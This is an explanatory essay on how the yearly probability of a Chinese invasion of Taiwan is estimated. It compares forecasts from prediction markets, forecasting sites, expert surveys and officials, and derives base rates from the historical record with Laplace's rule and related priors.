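# The annual probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan: how it is estimated, why estimates run from 1% to several percent, and what the numbers can support

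## What is being forecast, and what does "per year" mean?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The Chinese government claims it as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Forecasters, traders, academics and military officers have tried to estimate the chance that it will do so. Converted to a yearly rate, many of the published estimates lie between about 1% and 6.5%. Over a decade, a rate of 1% a year implies about a 10% chance of invasion, while 6.5% a year implies nearly 50%. To compare the estimates, readers need to know which event each one describes and over what period, and what a probability can mean for something that has never happened.

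### How Taiwan came to be in dispute

Japan ruled Taiwan as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China (ROC), then the government of the mainland, took control of the island. The ROC's ruling party, the Kuomintang, was fighting the Chinese Communist Party for control of the mainland, and lost. In 1949 the Communists founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan (Congressional Research Service, *Taiwan*, 2026). According to a companion brief (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the PRC has never controlled the island, though its leaders say they would prefer to unify with it peacefully.

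The Kuomintang kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Voters first elected the full legislature directly in 1992 and the president in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times. The current president, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, calls Taiwan a sovereign country. The Kuomintang, now in opposition, favours engagement with Beijing. The PRC's leader, Xi Jinping, has promised to "strive for peaceful reunification" and has said that he "will never promise to renounce the use of force". Taiwan's next presidential election is in January 2028, which matters for several forecasts.

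The United States is the other party to the dispute. It recognised the ROC as the government of China until 1 January 1979, then switched recognition to Beijing and announced the end of a mutual defence treaty in force since 1955. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed the same year, the United States supplies Taiwan with arms for its defence and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but does not promise to fight. American officials have mostly declined to say publicly whether they would intervene, a policy known as "strategic ambiguity". Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* urges them to reconsider it.

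The commitment became less clear in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, President Donald Trump said he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", and that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted in June that policy had not changed. Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), called the result "unstrategic ambiguity". This affects the probability of an invasion because Beijing's decision depends partly on what it expects Washington to do. US intelligence agencies expect Chinese leaders to weigh the chance of American intervention along with their own forces' readiness and Taiwan's politics, according to the 2026 threat assessment quoted in The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan*. A forecaster therefore has to guess both what American policy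 is and what Xi believes it is.

### The ladder of possible actions

An invasion is the most ambitious of several moves open to Beijing, and forecasts that sound alike often concern different moves.

China is already putting pressure on Taiwan without using force. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 953 Chinese sorties across its declared dividing line with the mainland in 2021 and 3,070 in 2024, according to figures reproduced in The Week. At the end of December 2025, Chinese forces encircled the main island in exercises and practised blocking its ports. According to the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), Beijing now wants near-constant pressure to produce movement towards unification on its own terms, not only to deter a declaration of independence.

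A quarantine would go a step further. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington defines it as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic in a given area. In one CSIS scenario, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" for ships bound for Taiwan, gives 48 hours' notice, and sends its coast guard to board vessels that have not filed their papers with Chinese authorities. Ships that comply still get through. The purpose is to establish that Beijing sets the terms for shipping to Taiwan, and CSIS expects that other countries would not treat the operation as an act of war. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* judges a quarantine more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion.

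A blockade is the use or threat of force to stop ships and aircraft reaching Taiwan, without a landing. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would lead it. Blockades can vary widely in severity. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* (von Sydow, 2024), a review of ten years of forecasts and scenarios by Alexis von Sydow of the Swedish National China Centre, describes a "joint blockade" campaign in PLA texts that includes missile strikes, air strikes and naval raids. Such a campaign is hard to tell from an outright attack. Researchers presenting CSIS's *Lights Out*, a study based on 26 runs of a wargame, described a milder form that begins with coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships. That opening looks like a quarantine under the definition in CSIS's own quarantine study.

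Beijing could also seize one of the smaller outlying islands that Taipei governs, such as Kinmen, Matsu or Pratas. The PLA is clearly capable of this, but the analysts in von Sydow's review tend to think that such a seizure alone would carry a large political risk for a doubtful strategic gain, and they usually treat it as part of a larger campaign.

China could also launch missile and air strikes on Taiwan, which the Pentagon calls a joint firepower strike campaign. The PLA practised strikes on land and sea targets during 2024. The Pentagon's category of "coercion short of war" can include conventional strikes on Taiwan's political and military targets (Taipei Times, 2025), though most people would call such strikes war.

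A landing on the main island is at the top of the ladder. The PLA would first try to win control of the sea and air. It would then have to ferry troops, vehicles and supplies across a strait known for bad weather, to the few suitable beaches, which Taiwan has heavily fortified and which have mountains and cities behind them. Almost none of the writers covered in von Sydow's review think China could expect a quick and easy victory. But a successful landing would remove Taiwan's government, whereas with a blockade Beijing would have to rely on that government giving way. The Pentagon expects that this decisiveness will probably make a landing more appealing to Beijing if its other options narrow.

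From here on, "invasion" means an attempt to land forces on Taiwan's main island and take control of it, unless a cited forecast defines it otherwise. The attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, and however the war began. Joel Wuthnow, whose *Foreign Affairs* article The Week quotes, distinguishes a war Beijing chooses after weighing the risks from one it thinks Taiwan has forced on it, for instance by formally declaring independence. He adds that a war started by accident or miscalculation may be more likely than either.

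Chinese actions short of invasion matter even to someone interested only in invasion. Several analysts expect any invasion to begin with a blockade, though a blockade need not lead to a landing. Every invasion is also a use of force, so the probability of "some use of force" is at least as high as the probability of invasion, and it may be far higher. In 2022 the American scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro predicted a "100% chance of some sort of use of ..." within five years. This was not a forecast of invasion, because a missile strike or the capture of Pratas would have fulfilled it.

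### From one year to ten

Von Sydow says a complete forecast needs an unambiguous outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. Timeframes range from a few months to several decades, so comparing forecasts requires converting them to a common timeframe.

An annual probability is the chance that the event happens within a given year, if it has not happened before. A cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once by a stated date. Suppose the annual probability is p. The chance of getting through one year without an invasion is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and whatever is left over is the chance of at least one invasion:

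cumulative = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, the chance of five years without an invasion is 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so the chance of an invasion in that time is 4.9%. Over ten years it is 9.6%. At 6.5% a year, the chance of an invasion is 28.5% over five years and 48.9% over ten.

Multiplying an annual probability by ten overstates the ten-year probability, because each year's risk applies only if no invasion has happened already. At 1% a year the error is small (10% instead of 9.6%), but at 6.5% multiplication gives 65% instead of about 49%. At that rate, the chance of nine years passing without an invasion is about 55%, so the tenth year adds only 3.5 percentage points to the total.

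| Annual probability | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Years until an invasion is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 69 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 34 |
| 4% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 17 |
| 6.5% | 28.5% | 48.9% | 10 |

To go the other way, from a cumulative figure to a yearly one, rearrange the formula:

p = 1 − (1 − cumulative)^(1/n)

Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in 2023 that the chance of an invasion within ten years was above 50%. Putting 0.5 and n = 10 into the formula gives 6.7%, so his claim implies an annual probability above that. The number of years can also be a fraction. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract on an invasion has six months left and implies a 2% chance, then n is 0.5 and the annual rate is just under 4%.

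The two rates give probabilities that differ by a factor of 6.5 over one year but only about 5 over ten, because no probability can rise above 100% and the higher one gets closer to that limit. Two people's forecasts can therefore look further apart or closer together depending on the horizon the questioner chooses, even if neither person changes their mind.

Both formulas are exact only if the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for Taiwan. The Straits Times reported in *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely, but saw more danger afterwards if Lai's party wins again. A risk of 1% a year for five years and then 11.7% a year for the next five also comes to about 49% over the decade. Converting that total to an annual rate gives 6.5%, which is too high for the first five years and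 too low for the next five. An annual rate worked out from a long horizon is best read as a kind of average, and is a poor guide to next year in particular.

### What a probability means for a single event

A one-in-six chance of rolling a four can refer to a frequency, because about a sixth of the results are fours over many rolls of a die. The chance that China invades Taiwan in 2027 can't be measured this way, because the year happens only once and China will either invade or not.

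The usual answer is that such a probability is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Betting is one way to make the idea concrete. Take a ticket that pays one dollar if China invades Taiwan during 2027. Someone whose probability is 6.5% should think it worth up to six and a half cents. Someone at 1% should be glad to sell it for anything over one cent, so at a price of three cents they would trade and each would believe they had the better of the deal. (The illustration leaves out fees, and also the awkward fact that a dollar might buy rather less in the middle of a war between the world's two largest economies.)

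Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. It is a logical error to give invasion a higher probability within five years than within ten, or to consider an invasion more likely than a use of force of any kind. Consistency alone cannot settle a disagreement between someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 6.5%, because both can hold consistent beliefs.

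Calibration tests forecasts against outcomes by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave 10%, across subjects such as elections, coups and epidemics, about one in ten should have happened. If a forecaster gives 6.5% to each of 200 unrelated events, about 13 should happen; if the right figure were 1%, about two would. A good record over many questions is a reason to take that forecaster's number for Taiwan seriously, but the evidence is indirect, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to a decision that a few people in Beijing will make largely in secret. Von Sydow raises a related worry, that an invasion of Taiwan may be so unprecedented that no method based on historical data can forecast it reliably.

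Informed people's estimates of the yearly risk of invasion differ by a factor of six or more, and nothing above explains why. Investors, diplomats and scholars can all follow the same Chinese exercises, shipbuilding and speeches. On 8 October 2026 Michael DeSombre, a senior US diplomat, told CNBC that global investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict in the Taiwan Strait by the following year (*Strait war risk exaggerated*, Taipei Times, 2026). Other American officials had been calling an invasion in that period "unlikely", a word that hides the disagreement because it fits both 1% and 6.5%.

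## What have forecasters, experts and officials estimated?

Most specialists on the Taiwan Strait do not put numbers on the risk of war. Von Sydow looked for every major forecast of a conflict published in English or Chinese between 2013 and 2023 and listed twenty, none of which states a probability. Several give only a direction. Li Peishan, writing in a Taiwanese journal in 2022, called the risk "daily growing", which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 5% to 10%. Others only rank Beijing's options, such as by calling a long campaign of pressure more likely than an invasion. Those that give a level use words such as "low" or, in Linda Jakobson's case in 2021, "highly unlikely".

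The search found nothing from mainland China and no public study that used a formal statistical model to estimate the chance of a conflict, though von Sydow assumes that governments have classified models. None of the forecasters started from how often comparable events have happened, and hardly any scholar attached a timeframe to an invasion. Given these gaps, von Sydow rates the reliability of the individual forecasts as "not high", but still finds enough agreement to outline a consensus that the risk is low and rising, mainly because China's forces are catching up with America's. The Diplomat's *Most Experts Agree*, a summary for general readers, suggests that even these forecasts may be too high, because they were based on military and political factors and mostly left out what a war would cost China's economy.

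Serving and retired officials tend to give dates, several of which Von Sydow collects. Admiral Phil Davidson said in 2021 that the threat of an invasion attempt would become manifest within six years. In 2022 Admiral Mike Gilday thought an invasion could come that year or the next. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2021 that one could come within two years, and said the same in 2023. General Mike Minihan wrote in a memo, later leaked, that his gut told him the United States would be at war with China in 2025. Minihan was wrong. Gilday and O'Brien are harder to judge because they said only that an invasion could happen, which is also consistent with a risk of 1% a year.

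According to more reassuring reports, Washington considers an invasion before 2028 unlikely. Strom (2026), in *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term*, traces these reports to two current US officials, one former official and one other person familiar with the matter. None of the four is quoted giving a percentage either.

Matt Pottinger's forecast of a better than even chance of invasion within ten years is an exception, because it specifies an event, a probability and a deadline. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an analysis published by the US Air Force's Air University, is at the high end of the estimates. It lists 13 factors that should affect Xi's timing and concludes that an invasion is "likely within the next one to three years". If "likely" means better than even, and the window is the full three years, the annual rate is at least 21%. The analysis argues that waiting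 beyond the window would leave Xi in a weaker position on 11 of the 13 factors. If so, invading soon is better for him than invading later. That does not quite support the conclusion, because most of the probability depends on whether invading is better for him than not invading.

### Forecasting crowds

Numerical estimates come mainly from websites where anyone can post a forecast. One is Metaculus, where members earn points for accuracy. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is a Metaculus question with several deadlines, the last in 2035. By mid-November 2025, 886 people had taken part, and the site's combined forecast was 0.4% for an invasion before 2026 and 10% for one before 2028. The 10% forecast covered two years and six weeks, which is equivalent to 4.8% a year.

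Metaculus forecasts had been higher earlier in 2025, at 5% for an invasion before 2026, 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. These figures imply an 80% chance of no invasion before 2028 and a 70% chance of none before 2030. If there is no invasion before 2028, the chance of one in the next two years is therefore 10 in 80, or 12.5%, which is about 6.5% a year.

The same calculation gives 8.2% a year for 2026 and 2027, and 3.4% a year for 2030 to 2034. The crowd apparently expected a few dangerous years followed by a calmer period, or people may have answered the question about 2035 without thinking much about how it fit with their answer for 2030. Anyone quoting Metaculus that day could accurately have reported an annual risk of 3.4%, 6.5% or 8.2%, depending on the years they chose.

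By November the implied rate for 2026 and 2027 had fallen from 8.2% to 4.9%. Both figures cover the same two calendar years, so a shrinking window can't explain the drop. Either people changed their minds or different people joined. Yet the three considerations that members had voted to the top of the page by then were all marked as making an invasion more likely: new Chinese landing barges, Xi's re-election as party leader and Taiwan's domestic politics.

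Metaculus also has related questions about other events, which fewer people answer. In November 2025, 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale Chinese blockade before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. Both work out at about 12% a year, more than double the annual rate for an invasion before 2028. On a separate question, 59 forecasters gave a 13% chance that the PRC will control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. That question would count a negotiated surrender but not a failed landing, so the 13% is not a forecast of invasion.

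The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), run by the American research organisation RAND, published a much lower estimate. Its question, *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*, covers a rolling six-month window, and forecasters update their answers as the window moves. The consensus for the six months from 1 December 2025 was 1%, which doubles to 2% a year. The site shows whole percentages, so the true consensus may have been anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 1% to 3% a year.

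That 1% also covers far more than a landing, since a blockade or a missile strike would count. It excludes only action against the smaller islands. A participant who gave 1% for the window starting in late September 2025 stressed in a note on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site that only the main island counts. These forecasters can't have put the chance of an invasion alone above 1% for the half-year.

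RAND's figure and the Metaculus blockade figure date from within a few weeks of each other, but they are hard to reconcile. RAND's forecasters gave a blockade at most a 1% chance by June 2026. For Metaculus's 40% chance by 2030 to be right as well, the risk would have to jump to about 13% a year as soon as RAND's six-month forecast period ended. Nobody has proposed a reason for so sharp a jump, so it is more likely that the two groups disagree.

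### Prices

On Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, people bet money on whether China will invade Taiwan. Traders usually read a price of nine cents on a one-dollar contract as a 9% chance. Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) recorded prices on 11 April 2026 of 4% for an invasion by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 9% by the end of December.

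The December price converts to 12% a year, nearly twice the 6.5% at the upper end of this comparison. The September price converts to 14% and the June price to 17%. The higher rates for earlier deadlines look more like a quirk in how markets price small chances than a view about Beijing's plans. Read literally, they would mean traders thought the danger was greatest in the following eleven weeks and would ease through the rest of the year. It is hard to see why traders would have thought so, since US intelligence agencies reported that same spring that China had no fixed timeline and preferred to unify without force.

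Total trading volume on the end-of-2026 contract had reached $19.6 million by 11 April, according to Project Muninn. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* put the total at $25.4 million, from 33,872 traders. Volume overstates how much informed money stands behind a price, because it counts the same dollar each time it changes hands. About $950,000 was available to trade against when Struct made its count. The contract's rules are also broader than "invade" in its title suggests. They cover a military offensive meant to take control of any part of Taiwan's territory, including any inhabited island, so the contract would pay out in full for a landing on Kinmen.

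A longer contract opened on 17 March 2026. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026), its price on 29 July was 13 cents, which is equivalent to a probability of 9.3% a year over the remaining 17 months. Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026) described the traders as "a deep pool of market participants", but trades totalled only $574,200 at the time.

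Manifold runs similar markets with play money. Its users put the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 at 32% in May 2026, or about 10% a year. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* pays out according to how Metaculus settles its own question on a Chinese invasion.

### What experts say when asked

Surveys reach people who know more about China than the typical trader does. But their results are the easiest to misread, because most surveys report the share of respondents who chose each answer, which is not the probability of an invasion.

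In 2023, the Teaching, Research and International Policy project asked international relations scholars whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Von Sydow reports that 354 scholars, asked for a probability, gave a median in the band from 10% to 19%. Asked what they thought would happen, 22 out of 363, or 6%, said China would use force. These answers are consistent, because a scholar who thinks there is a 15% chance of force should say, if made to choose, that it won't happen. Either figure would be an accurate report of the poll, but only the 10% to 19% band is an estimate of risk.

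The scholars' median is high, but "use force" covers everything from a missile strike to a landing. Converting it into an estimate for invasion requires guessing what fraction of uses of force would be invasions, and the survey provides no basis for that guess. If the fraction were one in five, the median would imply a 2% to 4% chance of invasion a year.

The most alarming headline figure comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Seventy per cent agreed that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, including 21% who agreed strongly. Overall agreement has risen steeply, from 50% two editions earlier, when 30% disagreed, and 65% in the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035*, when 24% disagreed.

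If people agree when they think the event more likely than not, 70% agreement means that the median respondent puts the probability above 50% over ten years, or more than 6.7% a year, as Pottinger does. The average is much less certain. It would be about 35% if those who agreed were barely above 50% and everyone else was at zero, and about 85% if those who agreed were certain and everyone else was just below 50%. Over ten years, these correspond to annual rates of 4.2% and 17%. The assumption about what agreement means is also doubtful, since about half the sample agreed only "somewhat", and some of them may have meant that they found the idea plausible.

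China specialists gave a very different answer to nearly the same question when CSIS polled 64 of them in August and September 2022. The group included 28 former senior US officials, 23 former government analysts and 13 academics and think-tank experts. Asked about an amphibious invasion in the next ten years, 8% called it likely, 27% unlikely and 63% "possible". But 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would escalate its use of force short of invasion, such as with a blockade.

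Opinion may well have hardened in the three years between the 8% and the 70%, but the surveys also offered different answers. CSIS included "possible" as a middle option, and nearly two-thirds of the specialists chose it. The Atlantic Council asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a flat statement that China will try, and in the edition that found 65% agreement, only about one in ten did neither. A specialist who put the chance at 30% could choose "possible" in the CSIS survey but was asked to agree or disagree in the Atlantic Council's.

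Answers also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In the CSIS poll, none of the former senior officials called an invasion likely, and 79% of them chose "possible". Among the other respondents, 17% thought it likely or very likely. Former officials may have better judgment on the question, or they may be more used to avoiding firm predictions.

CSIS ran a second survey in late 2023, this time with a Taiwanese think tank. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts what China would do over the following five years if it had one of two aims. If Beijing wanted to force immediate unification, 77% of the Taiwanese experts thought an invasion likely or very likely, as did a slightly smaller share of the Americans. If it wanted only to punish or coerce Taiwan, the great majority of both groups thought an invasion unlikely. These answers assume that Beijing has already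 adopted the aim, so a forecast also needs the probability that it does, which the survey did not ask for. For example, if an invasion has a 70% chance once Beijing has decided on immediate unification, and Beijing has a 10% chance of deciding this within five years, then the risk by that route is 7% over five years, or about 1.4% a year.

Only 27% of the same American experts and 17% of the Taiwanese experts agreed that China could carry out an invasion with the forces it had.

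The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, surveys experts every year about a vaguer event than an invasion. For *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), it sent a list of thirty possible conflicts to about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts in November 2025. About 620 of them, or 4%, replied, and they may be more worried about war than those who didn't. They rated the likelihood of a "severe cross-strait crisis" in 2026 as moderate, which the survey defines as an even chance.

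Chinese pressure that escalates and draws in the United States and other countries would count as a crisis in that sense, even without a landing or a blockade. There is also reason to doubt that respondents had 50% in mind, because they rated 28 of the 30 conflicts as moderately or highly likely. If each of those had at least an even chance, we would expect at least about 14 of them within the year. With only three options, respondents probably chose "moderate" for anything serious that wasn't already happening.

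### The estimates side by side

The table lists these estimates, with those that concern an invasion ordered from lowest to highest annual rate. The rates assume that the risk is constant over the period each estimate covers. "None" means that the estimate can't be validly converted to an annual rate.

| Source | Event | Date | Period | Stated | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack, main island only | Dec 2025 | 6 months | 1% | 2% |
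| casens' question on Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Nov 2025 | To end of 2027 | 10% | 4.8% |
| Metaculus, same question | Full-scale invasion | Earlier in 2025 | To end of 2034 | 41% | 5–6% |
| Metaculus, same question | Full-scale invasion | Earlier in 2025 | To end of 2029 | 30% | 7–8% |
| Pottinger, quoted by von Sydow | Invasion | Apr 2023 | 10 years | Over 50% | Over 6.7% |
| Polymarket price, from Orrery | Invasion | 29 Jul 2026 | To end of 2027 | 13% | 9.3% |
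| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | May 2026 | To end of 2029 | 32% | 10% |
| Polymarket price, from Project Muninn | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | 11 Apr 2026 | To end of 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* | Invasion | – | 1 to 3 years | "Likely" | Over 21%, if "likely" means over half |
| Blockade question on Metaculus, shown with casens' | Full-scale blockade | Nov 2025 | To end of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
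| Scholars' poll, reported by von Sydow | Any use of force | 2023 | 1 year | Median 10–19% | 10–19% |
| Stares | Severe crisis | Nov 2025 | 2026 | "Even chance" | 50%, if taken literally |
| Aylward and colleagues | Attempt to take Taiwan by force | Nov–Dec 2025 | 10 years | 70% of respondents agree | None |
| CSIS | Amphibious invasion | Aug–Sep 2022 | 10 years | 8% of respondents say "likely" | None |
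| Lin and colleagues | Invasion, if Beijing seeks immediate unification | Nov–Dec 2023 | 5 years | 77% of Taiwanese respondents say "likely" or "very likely" | None |

Most of the numerical estimates for an invasion in the table are between about 5% and 10% a year, so 6.5% is typical, and some of the markets are well above it. The closest estimate to 1% is RAND's 2%, which also covers blockades and missile strikes, so its forecasters' rate for an invasion alone may well have been 1% or less. The other support for a very low figure comes from specialists who describe the probability in words, as "low" or "highly unlikely".

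RAND's forecasters may differ from the others partly because they were asked about a different period. RAND's window closed on 1 June 2026, while the Metaculus and Manifold questions run for years. A forecaster could, without contradiction, have put the risk at 1% for that half-year and at 5% or more for each year after 2027, which is roughly how American officials were describing it in October 2026. The Metaculus forecasts of early 2025, however, implied a rate that was highest for 2026 and 2027 and fell afterwards. Forecasters therefore disagree about when the risk is highest as well as how large it is, and two people can give the same ten-year probability while expecting the risk to peak in different years.

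The agreement among estimates in the 5% to 10% range is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Manifold's traders are betting on what Metaculus will decide. Project Muninn publishes its own estimate of the invasion risk and lists Polymarket prices among its inputs. Anyone who forecasts on one of these sites can look up the others first, and probably does. Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy, as von Sydow notes, but it works best when the errors are independent, and these forecasters are partly copying one another.

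The blockade question and the rows below it can't be compared directly with the rows above. The Atlantic Council's 70% is a share of people and covers ten years, while Metaculus' 10% is a probability and covers two, so the sevenfold difference between them doesn't measure disagreement.

No row in the table shows what probability China specialists give an invasion. CSIS surveyed many of the best-known ones in 2022 and 2023, but both times it asked them to choose between words such as "possible" instead of giving percentages. The typical specialist who chose "possible" may have meant 5% over the decade, or 40%. Apart from Pottinger's, the available numbers come mostly from hobbyists and traders.

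## What does the historical record support on its own?

China has not landed troops on Taiwan's main island in any of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. Many forecasters start from a fact like this and then ask what has changed. The science writer Tom Chivers (2021) described how six "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, estimated the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. One argued that the chance of an attack within five years had to be below 50%. Seventy years contain 14 five-year periods. If each period had a 50% chance of an invasion, the chance of no invasion in all 14 would be one in 2^14, or about one in 16,000.

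If the risk had been 6.5% in every year since 1950, the chance of 76 years without an invasion would have been 0.935^76, or 0.6%. That chance would have been 4.5% at a risk of 4% a year, about 22% at 2%, and about 47% at 1%. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate that would have left a 5% chance of seeing no events. Solving (1 − p)^76 = 0.05 gives a limit of 3.9% a year.

A constant annual rate of 6.5% therefore fits the record badly. A rate of 1% fits it well, but 0.1% and 0.001% fit even better, so a run of years without an invasion can only set an upper limit on the rate. Estimating the rate itself requires an assumption about how plausible each rate was before considering the record.

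### Laplace's rule

The best-known assumption comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, an 18th-century French mathematician who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. Laplace treated every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before looking at any evidence. Statisticians call a starting belief like this a prior, and this one a uniform prior.

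The next step is to weight each rate by how well it predicts what happened. A rate of p gives n years without an invasion a probability of (1 − p)^n, so high rates lose nearly all their weight. The estimate for next year is the weighted average of all the rates:

estimate = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The top one equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the bottom one equals 1/(n + 1), so their ratio is 1/(n + 2). With n = 76, the estimate is 1/78, or about 1.3% a year.

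If there have been S events in n years, the rule becomes (S + 1)/(n + 2). This equals the simple frequency after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an invasion and one without. For Taiwan, the imaginary invasion is the only one in the calculation. The uniform prior also implies that a forecaster with no evidence should have put the chance of an invasion in 1950 at 50%.

Another common prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. In effect it adds half an event instead of a whole one, so the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), or 0.65% a year, about half of Laplace's figure. We can't tell from the history of the Taiwan Strait which prior is better. Both were designed for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but anyone asked about Taiwan knows something about it.

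Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how we divide up time, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate with earthquakes in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If we treat the whole 76 years as a single trial without an invasion, the chance of one in the next 76 years is 1/3. If we treat each year as a trial, it is almost 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this problem. After T years without an event, it puts the chance of none in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T). For Taiwan, that makes the chance of an invasion 1.3% over one year, the same as before, and 11.6% over ten.

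The RAND Forecasting Initiative explains Laplace's rule to its forecasters and has them treat each day as a trial. Applying the rule to the main island's history since 1950 gives about 0.7% for a six-month period, which rounds to the forecasters' 1% consensus of December 2025. The main island had also not been blockaded or attacked in any other way since 1950, so their forecast may be little more than the base rate.

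### When to start counting

A natural place to start is 1950, because the Republic of China's government moved to Taipei in December 1949. But a forecaster could also defend starting in 1979, when the United States switched recognition to Beijing, or in 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before the island's presidential election. Another option is 2013, Xi Jinping's first full year in power.

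| Count starts in | Years without a landing, to 2025 | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys' prior | Rate that leaves a 5% chance of no landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 76 | 1.3% | 0.65% | 3.9% |
| 1979 | 47 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| 1996 | 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 2013 | 13 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 20.6% |

The estimates in the table run from 0.65% to 6.7%, a slightly wider range than 1% to 6.5%. They all rest on the same fact, that China has not invaded Taiwan, and differ only because they use different starting years and priors.

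The figure for 2013 is higher because the record is shorter, not because China became more dangerous under Xi. The rule would give 6.7% for any 13 years without an event, even if relations were friendly throughout. The imaginary invasion has more influence on a shorter record, which raises the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does particularly badly when the observation period is short and there is prior reason to expect a long wait. Thirteen years without an invasion are weak evidence for an annual risk of 1% over one of 6.5%, since the chance of no invasion in that time was 88% at the lower rate and 42% at the higher.

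Forecasters face this problem with any event that is rare or unprecedented. A forecasting course, *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, asks whether an estimate of the chance of war between France and the United States should take account of the Quasi-War, which the two countries fought at sea in the 1790s. There is no general rule for deciding, so forecasters have to make a political judgment about whether the old conditions still resemble the new ones.

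### Counting the outlying islands

We can get some events into the sample by counting a broader kind, such as attempts to seize any inhabited territory held by Taipei. Polymarket's contracts cover roughly this kind of event.

In October 1949 about 9,000 PLA soldiers landed on Kinmen, and the defenders killed or captured nearly all of them. The landing was clearly an attempt to seize an inhabited island, but it came two months before the Nationalist government moved to Taipei, so a count that starts in 1950 excludes it.

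The closest the PLA has come to the kind of invasion people now forecast was its capture of Hainan, an island almost as large as Taiwan. The PLA landed in April 1950 and took the island in about two weeks, with a great deal of help from Communist fighters who already controlled much of the interior.

In January 1955, between 5,000 and 10,000 Chinese troops overwhelmed 1,086 defenders on Yijiangshan (Zuljan 2019, *Taiwan Strait War 1954-1955*). The campaign as a whole counts as a seizure of "inhabited" territory, though Yijiangshan alone is a doubtful case because it was a small outpost held by a garrison. Its loss exposed the nearby Dachen Islands, and the US Navy evacuated more than 15,000 civilians from them before the PLA moved in.

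The 1958 crisis is harder to classify. On 23 August, Chinese guns fired about 43,000 shells at Kinmen, beginning a bombardment that in effect blockaded the island. China had drawn up plans that spring to seize Kinmen and Matsu (Zuljan 2019, *Taiwan Strait War 1958*) and hoped that military pressure would make the Nationalists withdraw. It did not land on Kinmen, so 1958 counts as an attempted seizure only if coercion aimed at gaining territory is enough without a landing. The missile tests of 1995 and 1996 don't count even by that definition, since China made no move to take any territory.

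That leaves two years with an attempt, 1950 and 1955, and Laplace's rule gives 3/78, or 3.8% a year. Adding 1958 raises the figure to 5.1%, and starting in 1949 to include the battle for Kinmen raises it to 6.3%. Sevilla and Erdil's reasoning implies that this last step is a mistake, because we can't learn how often attempts happen from an event we used to choose the starting date. Leaving Kinmen out of the count brings the estimate back to about 5%. Starting in 1959 instead gives 67 years without an attempt and a rate of 1.4%.

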